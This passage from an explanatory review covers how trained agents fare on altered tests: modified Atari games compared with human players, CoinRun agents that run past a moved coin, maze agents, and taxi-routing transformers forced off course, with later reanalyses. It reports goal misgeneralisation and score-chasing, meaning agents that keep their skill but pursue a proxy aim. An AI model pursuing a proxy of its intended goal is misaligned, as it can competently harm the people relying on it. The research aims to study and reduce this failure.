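| Seaquest, enemies removed | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
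| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, which the team attributes to fatigue or to routes that no longer fit the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other image-based agents lost more. SCoBots had the smallest loss, about 20% overall, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

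IMPALA's average on the altered games was still above the professional's, despite its large losses. An agent that starts at three times the professional's score can lose half its own score and still be ahead. The reason for IMPALA's advantage is unclear. Blüml and colleagues suggest its more complex network in one place and its training method in another. They also describe PPO's network in two different ways, one of which matches IMPALA's, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the network was responsible.

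### From a drop to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent that had really learned a game would keep its score on an easier version, so an agent whose score drops must have learned a shortcut. The strength of this inference depends on what the change removed.

It works best for Pong. Only the opponent's movement has changed, and only while the ball is coming towards the agent. Returning the ball takes no new skill, so the agents must have been using that movement. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Reliance on the opponent isn't inevitable. A PPO agent that saw the screen with the background removed scored 18 on normal Pong and 12 on the altered version.

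Shifting the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels is also good evidence, because the change hardly affects play and people barely notice it. By the formula above, DQN's performance fell by 91% and PPO's by only 19%. DQN's policy clearly depended on the exact position of the shields, but the test doesn't show how. DQN may have memorised firing positions, or the network may have reacted unpredictably to an unfamiliar image.

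Kangaroo is a weaker case. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her joey, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. The agents had learned to collect those points, and removing the monkeys removed the points. Blüml and colleagues call this misalignment because the agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. But the agents were trained to maximise the score, and they scored far higher than people did. PPO scored 13,525 on the original game, compared with 460 for the average participant. The standard training recipe makes agents more likely to favour fighting because it reduces every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so a rescue counts no more than a punch (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026, *JAXtari*). PPO's zero on the altered game shows that it could not climb to the joey from where it started, but not that it misread the original game. Seaquest has the same problem, because shooting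 enemies is a major source of points there.

In Freeway, the agents may have learned a sensible rule that stopped making sense. An agent that waits for a nearby car to pass will do well in traffic and will wait forever beside a parked one. This is only a guess, since the published scores don't record where the chickens got stuck. The results from a second version with stopped cars, labelled "edge", make a simple verdict even harder:

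| Freeway version | PPO | MDQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 34 | 33 |
| Cars stopped | 8 | 0 | 35 |
| Cars stopped, "edge" | 39 | 40 | 11 |

In one version, PPO and MDQN crossed the road more often than in normal traffic while IMPALA hardly crossed at all, and in the other version the results were reversed. A tester who used only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which agents had learned to cross a road.

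The agents also had no chance to adapt. Their networks were frozen after training, and most saw only the last four frames, so they couldn't notice over several minutes that something had changed and try another approach. It is reasonable to expect such an agent to keep using skills that still work, as in Pong, but less reasonable to expect it to discover a new source of points. Expecting it to handle colour changes falls between the two. In Boxing, all six image-based agents scored between 77 and 99 on the original and between −7 and −1 when their own boxer was red. Identifying their boxer by colour is a shortcut, but it had been the same colour in every frame of training, so nothing in the training data favoured a better rule.

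### Are people a fair comparison?

The human control is meant only to show that the altered games are not inherently harder. The evidence is convincing for Freeway, where people's scores doubled, and for Kangaroo, where they rose fivefold, but it is much weaker for some other games.

In Boxing, people scored −2.8 on the original game and −0.9 on the altered version, while random button presses scored 1.5 and 1.1. People did worse than random on both versions, so they had no skill to lose, but the performance-change formula still gives an improvement of 53%. In Pong, people's margin over random play grew from 5.4 points to 8.4, an improvement of about 55%. PPO's margin on the altered version was 5.6 points, so even after its collapse the agent played about as well as people did on the original game.

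The order of play also favoured the people, who all played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. Some of their improvement may therefore be due to practice. Having half of them play the altered version first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of changing the game. The groups were also small, with as few as eight people per game. In Frostbite, people's average score on the altered version was 7,540, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,369 to 15,306.

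People could also learn during the test. Fifteen minutes of play is about 54,000 frames, or 0.03% of the agents' training, but a person can change tactics after one bad round. A stricter comparison would count only each person's first game on the altered version, or give the agents some extra training on it. Participants had also read a description of the game. The Freeway description stated that all cars were stopped, although the team later asked players to identify the change. Players would also have known from crossing roads that a stopped car is not dangerous.

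Modifying a game can also change how easy it is to score. In one version of Asterix, the player becomes Obelix, and random play earns 2,063 points instead of 219. People's scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but part of that increase came from the easier scoring.

The agents still failed in Pong and Space Invaders, but the people had knowledge, instructions and feedback that the agents lacked. This weakens the broader claim in the study's title that these agents are "not even close to human intelligence". Comparison with other agents provides a useful second control. IMPALA trained on the same original game, saw the same kind of screen image and couldn't adapt either, yet it kept most of its score in Pong and all of it in Freeway with stopped cars. An agent that can't adapt during the test can therefore handle those two versions. No image-based agent in the study showed this for Boxing with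 a red player.

### Later work

If agents fail because they tie their behaviour to particular screen positions, describing the scene differently should help. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that receive a list of objects. Some agents received each object's position on the screen, and others received its position relative to the player's own character. If the whole scene moves by b, the relative position stays the same:

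(p + b) − (q + b) = p − q,

where p is the object's position and q is the player's. An agent that sees only relative positions therefore can't react to such a shift. The team trained PPO agents of each type for 40 million frames and tested them on ten HackAtari variants. In a separate test, they shifted the game within the screen without cutting anything off. These are the average losses:

| What the agent receives | HackAtari variants | Shifted picture |
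|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 7% | 88% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 62% | 44% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 30% | 50% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 7% | 5% |
| Relative positions, transformer | 4% | about 1% |

A transformer is a network that can process a list of objects in any order. The relative positions helped both networks a great deal, but they came from the game's memory, so these agents never had to find the objects in a picture.

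The image-based agent's 7% loss is misleadingly encouraging after the 2025 results. The average is an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results. The same agent lost 84% of its score in Frostbite with rearranged ice floes and 88% in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, and the average leaves out most failures that large. The Pong variant also hides the opponent only from agents that receive object lists, so the image-based agent was playing ordinary Pong. When the opponent was removed from the list, object-based agents given screen positions fell from 18 to about −20, while those given relative positions lost nothing. Even the best agent overall, the transformer with relative positions, lost 91% of its score in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

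Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Researchers can now make changes that they couldn't make by overwriting the game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, and the agents performed worse on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. They warn that some changes alter the difficulty, the objective or the best policy, and they ask testers to report visual changes, rule changes and simplifications separately.

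Language models might have some of the everyday knowledge that helped the human players. Delfosse and colleagues propose testing such models on altered Atari games, but their experiments cover only PPO. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trains a model that reads both images and text on Snake and a rotation puzzle, then tests it on seven Atari games. That training does not include the Atari games, but they are the ordinary versions, whose rules and pictures are familiar from decades of writing about them. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to HackAtari's method, although its games use symbols instead of pictures. One version of a game changes the story but keeps the correct solution. For example, the points of an abstract network become patients who may have infected one another. Another version adds irrelevant text to the rules and to the game's replies.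 Both are compared with the unaltered game.

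## A platform game with the coin moved

The Atari agents had no held-out test. CoinRun, a game built by OpenAI researchers in 2018, makes one possible because it has practically endless levels. A tester can try an agent on new levels of the same kind and then make a controlled change. Agents that do almost perfectly on the new levels often fail when the only change is the position of a coin.

### Thousands of levels from one generator

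In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a side-view landscape. It starts at the far left, and the coin is at the far right. Lava, monsters and other obstacles lie between them, and touching one ends the level. The agent's only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

A program creates the levels, a method called procedural generation. For each level, it draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can train an agent on exactly 500 levels and test it on levels it hasn't trained on.

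Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on a new level in every episode. All of them played for 256 million steps, however many levels they had. These are the success rates for agents with the image-processing network from IMPALA:

| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on unseen levels (%) |
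|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every time | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels largely memorised them and failed a third of new ones. As the number of training levels grew, the gap in success rate between training levels and new ones shrank from 33 percentage points to less than half a point. A smaller network still solved only 87.6% of new levels after training on 16,000. Standard remedies for memorisation, such as covering random patches of the screen, also helped, and making the agent's actions more random helped most.

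*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 16 games, the Procgen suite. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The team also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as Atari agents are trained. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

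By this standard, an agent trained on many thousands of CoinRun levels has learned to play. But the generator always puts the coin at the far right, even as it varies the landscape and obstacles, so testing the agent on any number of new seeds can't show whether it is heading for the coin or just for the right-hand end.

### Agents that run past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

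The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to explain the term.

Langosco and colleagues published their failure rates as a chart, but a replication gives exact figures. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on as many levels and for as many steps as Langosco's team had. It collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had moved. A crude program that only ran right, jumped right or moved down and right collected it by accident in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's extra 3.6 points may simply come from avoiding monsters and lava. If its score with the coin in the usual place was near the 98% in the table above, the drop was about 39 points, though the two teams' set-ups differ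 too much for an exact comparison.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used a different training algorithm and tested the coin's effect more directly by making it invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward as before, so seeing the coin had contributed almost nothing to its reward. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a player that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had a weak influence on their agents' behavior.

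The agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, since the coin had always been beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But PPO also trains a second part of the network, called the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. The critic had therefore learned to value reaching the wall, even though the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right.

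Small changes to training made a surprisingly large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it about a third as often, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last 20% of every level, and their agent could then collect coins anywhere.

### Mazes, keys and chests

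Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other settings. In one maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the testers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

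### Surviving skill and surviving aim

Suppose two agents each collect the moved coin in 59 of 100 levels. In the remaining 41, the first falls into lava, while the second runs past the coin and reaches the end of the level. The first agent needs practice at jumping, but more practice on ordinary levels would only make the second reach the end faster. Their success rates are identical, so a tester has to record how each failure happened as well as the number of failures.

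Langosco and colleagues count deaths and stuck runs separately from missed coins, but they do so on levels like those in training, so the counts can't show that the agents kept their skill when the coin was moved. Better evidence is that the agents dodged obstacles all the way to the end of the altered levels. Scores from edited Atari games often lack this kind of detail. Whether the skill remains is also a question for robot arms that ignore their instructions.

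"Aim" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about desires. Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be seen as performing that task well. They also require that the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. If no amount of tuning would let an agent reach the moved coin, it would have failed for lack of skill.

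Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path that an agent takes. One is that it was heading for some particular place, and the other is that it was following fixed reactions to whatever lay in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

P(goal-directed | path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev),

where p_agt is the probability of the path averaged over possible goals, and p_dev is its probability averaged over possible sets of reactions. A high value together with a low reward indicates goal misgeneralisation. The team tried this with scripted paths on a small grid. Paths to the goal's old position scored 0.9999, while paths that wandered at random until they hit a familiar route scored 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is still the agents' visible behaviour.

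Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training a partner that knew the order often showed it the way. When the testers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle, collecting penalties and doing far worse than an agent moving at random.

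A competent agent with the wrong aim can do more damage than an incompetent one, which usually achieves little. Improving the competent agent's skills may make the damage worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions. If the agent is wrong about what is rewarding, a more accurate model helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

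### Did training settle what the aim was?

A critic of the experiment can argue that the agent made no mistake. On every training level, collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward. The experimenters wanted the agent to pursue the coin, but nothing in the training indicated this. If they had wanted it to run to the end, they would have counted stopping for coins as a failure.

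Langosco and colleagues accept the premise. They write that goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable when rewards are this ambiguous, unless the learning method happens to favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this claim. Suppose two goals have the same best policies throughout training but conflict badly elsewhere, and the training method may return any capable agent that does best in training. The method may then return an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows that this can happen but does not establish how often it will.

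The missing information can be very small. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved and no reward was given. Their method, a proprietary one that their company Aligned AI was promoting, then produced two possible rewards, roughly "coin" and "right-hand end", and a person could choose between them. With that choice and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued both rewards, without the person's choice, collected it in 65.4%.

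So it is unfair to say that the original agent learned badly. But its held-out score would still have misled someone who wanted an agent that collects coins, and the objection covers only cases where the two aims matched perfectly in training. Agents also go wrong when training favours the intended aim only weakly. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The corner was then an imperfect guide to the cheese, yet the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

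Shah and colleagues describe another game, in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent from monsters but earn no points. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so overvaluing shields barely lowered their scores. When tested in 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

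### Which variety helps

If 2% of CoinRun's training levels have a moved coin, and an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in 55.5% of those levels, ignoring it lowers the agent's average success by only 0.02 × 44.5 = 0.9 percentage points. Surprisingly, this small penalty was enough to change the agent's behavior.

The 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three simple maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute called for different behavior. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third.

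The team instead chose training levels by regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Replaying high-regret levels therefore makes the rare, informative ones more common in training. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked at a share of 1%. The strongest version also edited levels and used a solver to calculate the best possible score. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share the team tried, down to 0.001%.

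Such a solver is rarely available outside simple games. When the editing method had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Replay cannot find a level that separates the two aims if the training set has none. Editing could still succeed, but only if the permitted edits included one that separated them, such as moving the cheese. Shah and colleagues had already identified this as the main difficulty, since a developer must anticipate which of the many features that stay fixed in training will matter later.

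The order of training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents, in one or two stages, to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually counted for more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. A preference seen with one pair of objects may therefore not hold for others.

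Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. For example, if both stages used a red object, the agent's preference for red grew stronger, and it learned less about the new object's shape than it otherwise would have. Adding variety late in training may therefore only partly correct an aim that an agent learned early. However, the effect of order was fairly small, and each agent had only one training run, with one type of network.

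## Taxi routes with forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to give taxi directions, forced them off their routes, and concluded that none had learned a coherent map of Manhattan. When a network directs a taxi into a street that doesn't exist, it may lack an accurate map, or it may have one and have lost track of the car's position. This makes the error harder to interpret than an agent running past the coin in CoinRun. Two years later, another team examined the inside of one of these networks and found an accurate map.

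### Three kinds of route

Vafa and colleagues started with New York taxi records from early 2014, which give the pickup and drop-off point of each ride. They placed these points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The records don't include the routes, so the team generated routes in three ways:

- Shortest paths: the shortest legal route between the two points (2.9 million routes).
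- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest route after adding random traffic delays to every street, repeated for 50 patterns of traffic (31 million routes).
- Random walks: random legal turns from a random starting point, for 3 to 100 moves, with the last intersection as the destination (91 million routes).

Each training example lists the origin, the destination, the compass direction of every move, and an end marker. The networks are transformers like GPT-2, an early language model, and were trained from scratch, without a map, to predict the next item in these lists. The shortest-path model has 89 million parameters, and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

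The held-out test used trips whose origin and destination pairs did not appear in training. The models produced a valid route, with only legal moves and the right end point, on 96 to 99% of these trips. For the shortest-path model, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible.

### What one wrong turn does

In the detour test, the tester overrules the model's chosen move with a fixed probability at every step. The taxi instead makes either a random legal move (random detours) or the legal move that the model ranked lowest (adversarial detours). The tester always leaves a legal way to reach the destination within the 100-move limit. The forced move goes into the list of directions, so the model has the information it needs to find a new route. A detour changes the meaning of the input, because the directions that would have been right without it no longer lead to the destination.

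These are the percentages of rides with a valid route:

| Model and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
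| Random walks, adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The figures have standard errors of up to 5 points, but the pattern is far too large to be chance. The shortest-path model's training routes average about 38 moves, so at a detour rate of 1%, roughly 0.99³⁸ = 68% of rides would have no detour. The model completed 69% of rides when detours were random and 66% when they were adversarial, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most rides that had one fail. The random-walk model trained on longer routes, so its rides probably had more detours, but it still completed practically all of them at the same detour rate.

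Network size can't explain this difference, because the noisy-shortest-path model collapsed too, despite being as large as the random-walk model. The amount of data may have contributed, but the kind of route is a more likely explanation. Random walks include many wrong turns, while a shortest path never includes one, so the shortest-path training data contained no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The two shortest-path models depended on staying on a familiar kind of route, much as some Atari agents depended on a moving opponent in Pong.

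Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello, using two existing models that predict the next move, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. Both played entirely legal games when no moves were replaced. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the model trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally and the other completed 97%.

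### Legal moves without knowledge of the position

On the held-out routes, all three models' top-ranked next move was legal nearly 100% of the time. A model with that accuracy may still have recovered very little of the map. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole map if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible route.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a player picks columns at random. Each column can hold 0 to 1,000 discs and is closed only at 1,000, so all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3% of positions. The player makes a legal move more than 99% of the time despite knowing nothing about the board. To tell two positions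 apart, a tester may need a long sequence of moves that is legal from one but eventually becomes illegal from the other.

Legal moves are harder to guess in Manhattan, where an untrained network picks one only 3% of the time. But the more than 4,500 intersections share only about a hundred different sets of legal moves, so a model could learn which set applies without knowing which intersection it had reached.

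Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that look further ahead. Both count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%.

The compression test uses two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a good map should treat them alike. The tester samples 30 complete continuations after the first route and checks whether the model also accepts every move in them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any move. The compression score is the average pass rate.

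The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different intersections or have different destinations. The tester finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as legal after only the first route. Precision is the share of the continuations the model separates in this way that are actually legal after only the first route.

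| Model | Legal next move (%) | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path models did badly on every test except predicting the next move. The random-walk model distinguished places almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. Its compression score was 100% when the testers checked only one move ahead, so the disagreements came later in the continuations.

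The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to one in ten thousand raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.79 and left both distinction scores at 0.97 or higher. At one in a million, its compression score reached 0.99 but its distinction recall fell to 0.11, because the model then accepted many illegal moves.

The team also asked each model for 6,400 routes between randomly chosen points and drew the street map that the routes implied. Wherever a model made an illegal move, the drawing program added the false street that best fit the rest of the route. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the team introduced errors into correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Random, isolated errors therefore don't explain the model's map.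 The model could still represent the streets correctly but sometimes track its position incorrectly, because its directions would then make sense from a different location.

The team also gave large language models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected the same clue after another set that left the same arrangements possible, which gave it a compression score of 0.21. This is weaker evidence than the detour results, because judging what an incomplete set of clues allows is a different task from finding the only possible arrangement, and a model may just be worse at it.

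### A map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reanalysed the random-walk model. At each move, the network's internal activity at a given layer is a list of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged these lists over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic signal for that place. They then predicted the taxi's position on new rides by choosing the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. At layer 18 of 48, this was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

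The signals also carried information about the streets. When the team passed an intersection's average activity through the network's output stage, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. They also trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to predict which intersection each legal move would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time, even from starting points left out of their training.

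A network may contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour, so the team also edited the signals. They took taxis one move from their destination and replaced the position signal with that of another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the team inserted the signal of a random intersection.

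Beckmann and colleagues found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Removing it cut the share of rides that reached their destination from 94% to 23% on the longest trips, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. The network's ability to follow the streets is therefore partly separate from its ability to head toward the destination, and a ride can fail if either is missing.

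### How the model loses its place

The network fits more than 4,500 position signals into a small part of its activity, so the signals overlap. The average angle between a signal and its nearest neighbour is 48°, whereas fully separate signals would be at 90°. Let w be the strength of the true intersection's signal at some moment, and let n be the activity at right angles to it. A wrong intersection, whose signal has direction u and lies at an angle θ to the true one, becomes the stronger of the two when

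n · u > w(1 − cos θ).

The noise along u has to exceed w at 90°, but only a third of w at 48°. The model can therefore act as if it were somewhere else when the true signal is weak and the noise is large.

Most such slips are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar signals, so when the model mistakes one intersection for another, its next move is often still legal. The model also tracks its position partly from the signals of recent moves, which often lets it recover.

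The harmful errors cluster where the taxi has already made many moves but is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Because the random walks wander, their destinations are typically only 9 moves from the start by the shortest route, compared with 32 in the rides used to draw the map. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary held-out rides. In the map-drawing rides, they made up 5.4% of positions but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

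Adversarial detours lead to the same situation by repeatedly sending the taxi away from its destination. The team repeated the most severe version, with a 75% detour rate, on 10,000 rides. The model reached its destination and stopped there on 63.6% of them, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% valid routes from a much smaller sample. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than a freely chosen one. The problem built up over many forced moves, as the rides became long, unlikely and distant from their goals.

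To test this explanation, the team edited the network's activity just before illegal moves in the map-drawing rides. Clearing the noise while keeping the true position signal cut the probability the model gave to illegal moves by 63 to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. Strengthening the true signal also lowered it. Both edits also worked on detour rides, where random edits of the same size cut that probability by at most 9%.

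In another experiment, the team added the correct position signal after every move. The share of map-drawing rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These results are good evidence that the model can use its map when it has the right position. But the team supplied that position, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found it unaided. The gain with detours also equals only about a quarter of the rides that had failed. The edit was crude, adding the same amount at one layer each time, and a better one might do more.

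This analysis also changes the interpretation of the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes tested, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the network's activity indicated the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The disagreement in the failed pairs therefore arose after the network had represented the shared location. With the routes unchanged, moving the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99 moves away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

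The test's strictness helps explain this. Thirty continuations of 85 moves each, the typical length for the most distant destinations, contain 2,550 moves. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, only about 8% of pairs would pass. A good score can also be misleading, because a model's continuations can be consistent but wrong. Very early in the training of a similar model, the compression score was 0.40 while only 1.8% of map-drawing rides were free of illegal moves.

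### The two models that collapsed

The random-walk model is the one that withstood detours best. It completed 93% of rides with adversarial detours at every other move, on average, and struggled only at the 75% rate. The collapse at detour rates of 1 to 10% occurred in the two shortest-path models. Beckmann and colleagues did not trace those models' errors, but they did search them for a map:

| Measure (%) | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
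|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7 | 17.1 | 99.6 |
| Next intersection correctly predicted | 23.5 | 12.2 | 89.2 |
| Intersections with exact legal moves recovered | 18.1 | 22.3 | 99.4 |
| Rides completed, 75% adversarial detours | 0.0 | 0.2 | 63.1 |

For these two models, the internal evidence largely agrees with the original verdict. The reanalysis overturns that verdict only for the random-walk model.

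Still, the shortest-path models contain some information about the streets. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe that identified the taxi's current intersection from the shortest-path model's activity 91% of the time, and Beckmann and colleagues got a similar result with their own probe. But when they used this probe's signals to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model made the appropriate move in only 20.5% of cases. A probe could recover much of the position information, but the model made little use of it in that form.

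The held-out score supports the same conclusion. Suppose a detour leaves the taxi at some intersection, and the tester starts a new ride from there to the same destination. This is now an ordinary trip, and the model completes about 99% of such trips when they resemble those in training. It must therefore contain a great deal of information about legal routes, but it seems to lack a way to use that information when the directions so far don't form a shortest path.

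### Changing the training objective

Standard training rewards a model only for predicting the next move. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second task, called NextLat. During training, a small extra network predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next move. This encourages the model to keep a compact summary of its situation that it can update with each move.

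Teoh and colleagues trained models on the random walks and tested them with random detours at the 75% rate. The model with standard training completed 85% of rides and the NextLat model completed 95%. A simpler method, in which the model predicts several future moves at once, also reached 95%. The original model had scored 74% at this rate, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Teoh and colleagues used narrower networks, trained for six passes through the data instead of one, and tested trips with a shortest route of at most 50 moves, half the original limit.

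Beckmann and colleagues later tested two of these models with adversarial detours at the same rate. NextLat completed 78.5% of rides and the equivalent model with standard training completed 77.5%, so NextLat's advantage almost disappeared with these harder detours. Both did much better than the original random-walk model, which completed 63.1%. Longer training and the change in the network's shape may each account for part of the improvement.

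Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to improve the shortest-path model by training it to predict several future moves and tying those predictions to its later internal states. With random detours at a rate of 1%, the share of valid routes rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. The gain is about twice its standard error, so it may be real, but changing the training routes made a much larger difference. The original random-walk model, trained with the standard objective, completed 99% of rides at the same detour rate. Compression also stayed low, rising only from 0.11 to 0.14.

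### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows in behavior on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Her failure reveals little about her understanding of other minds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that evaluators of AI models often overlook this distinction and treat good performance as proof of competence and bad performance as proof that it is missing.

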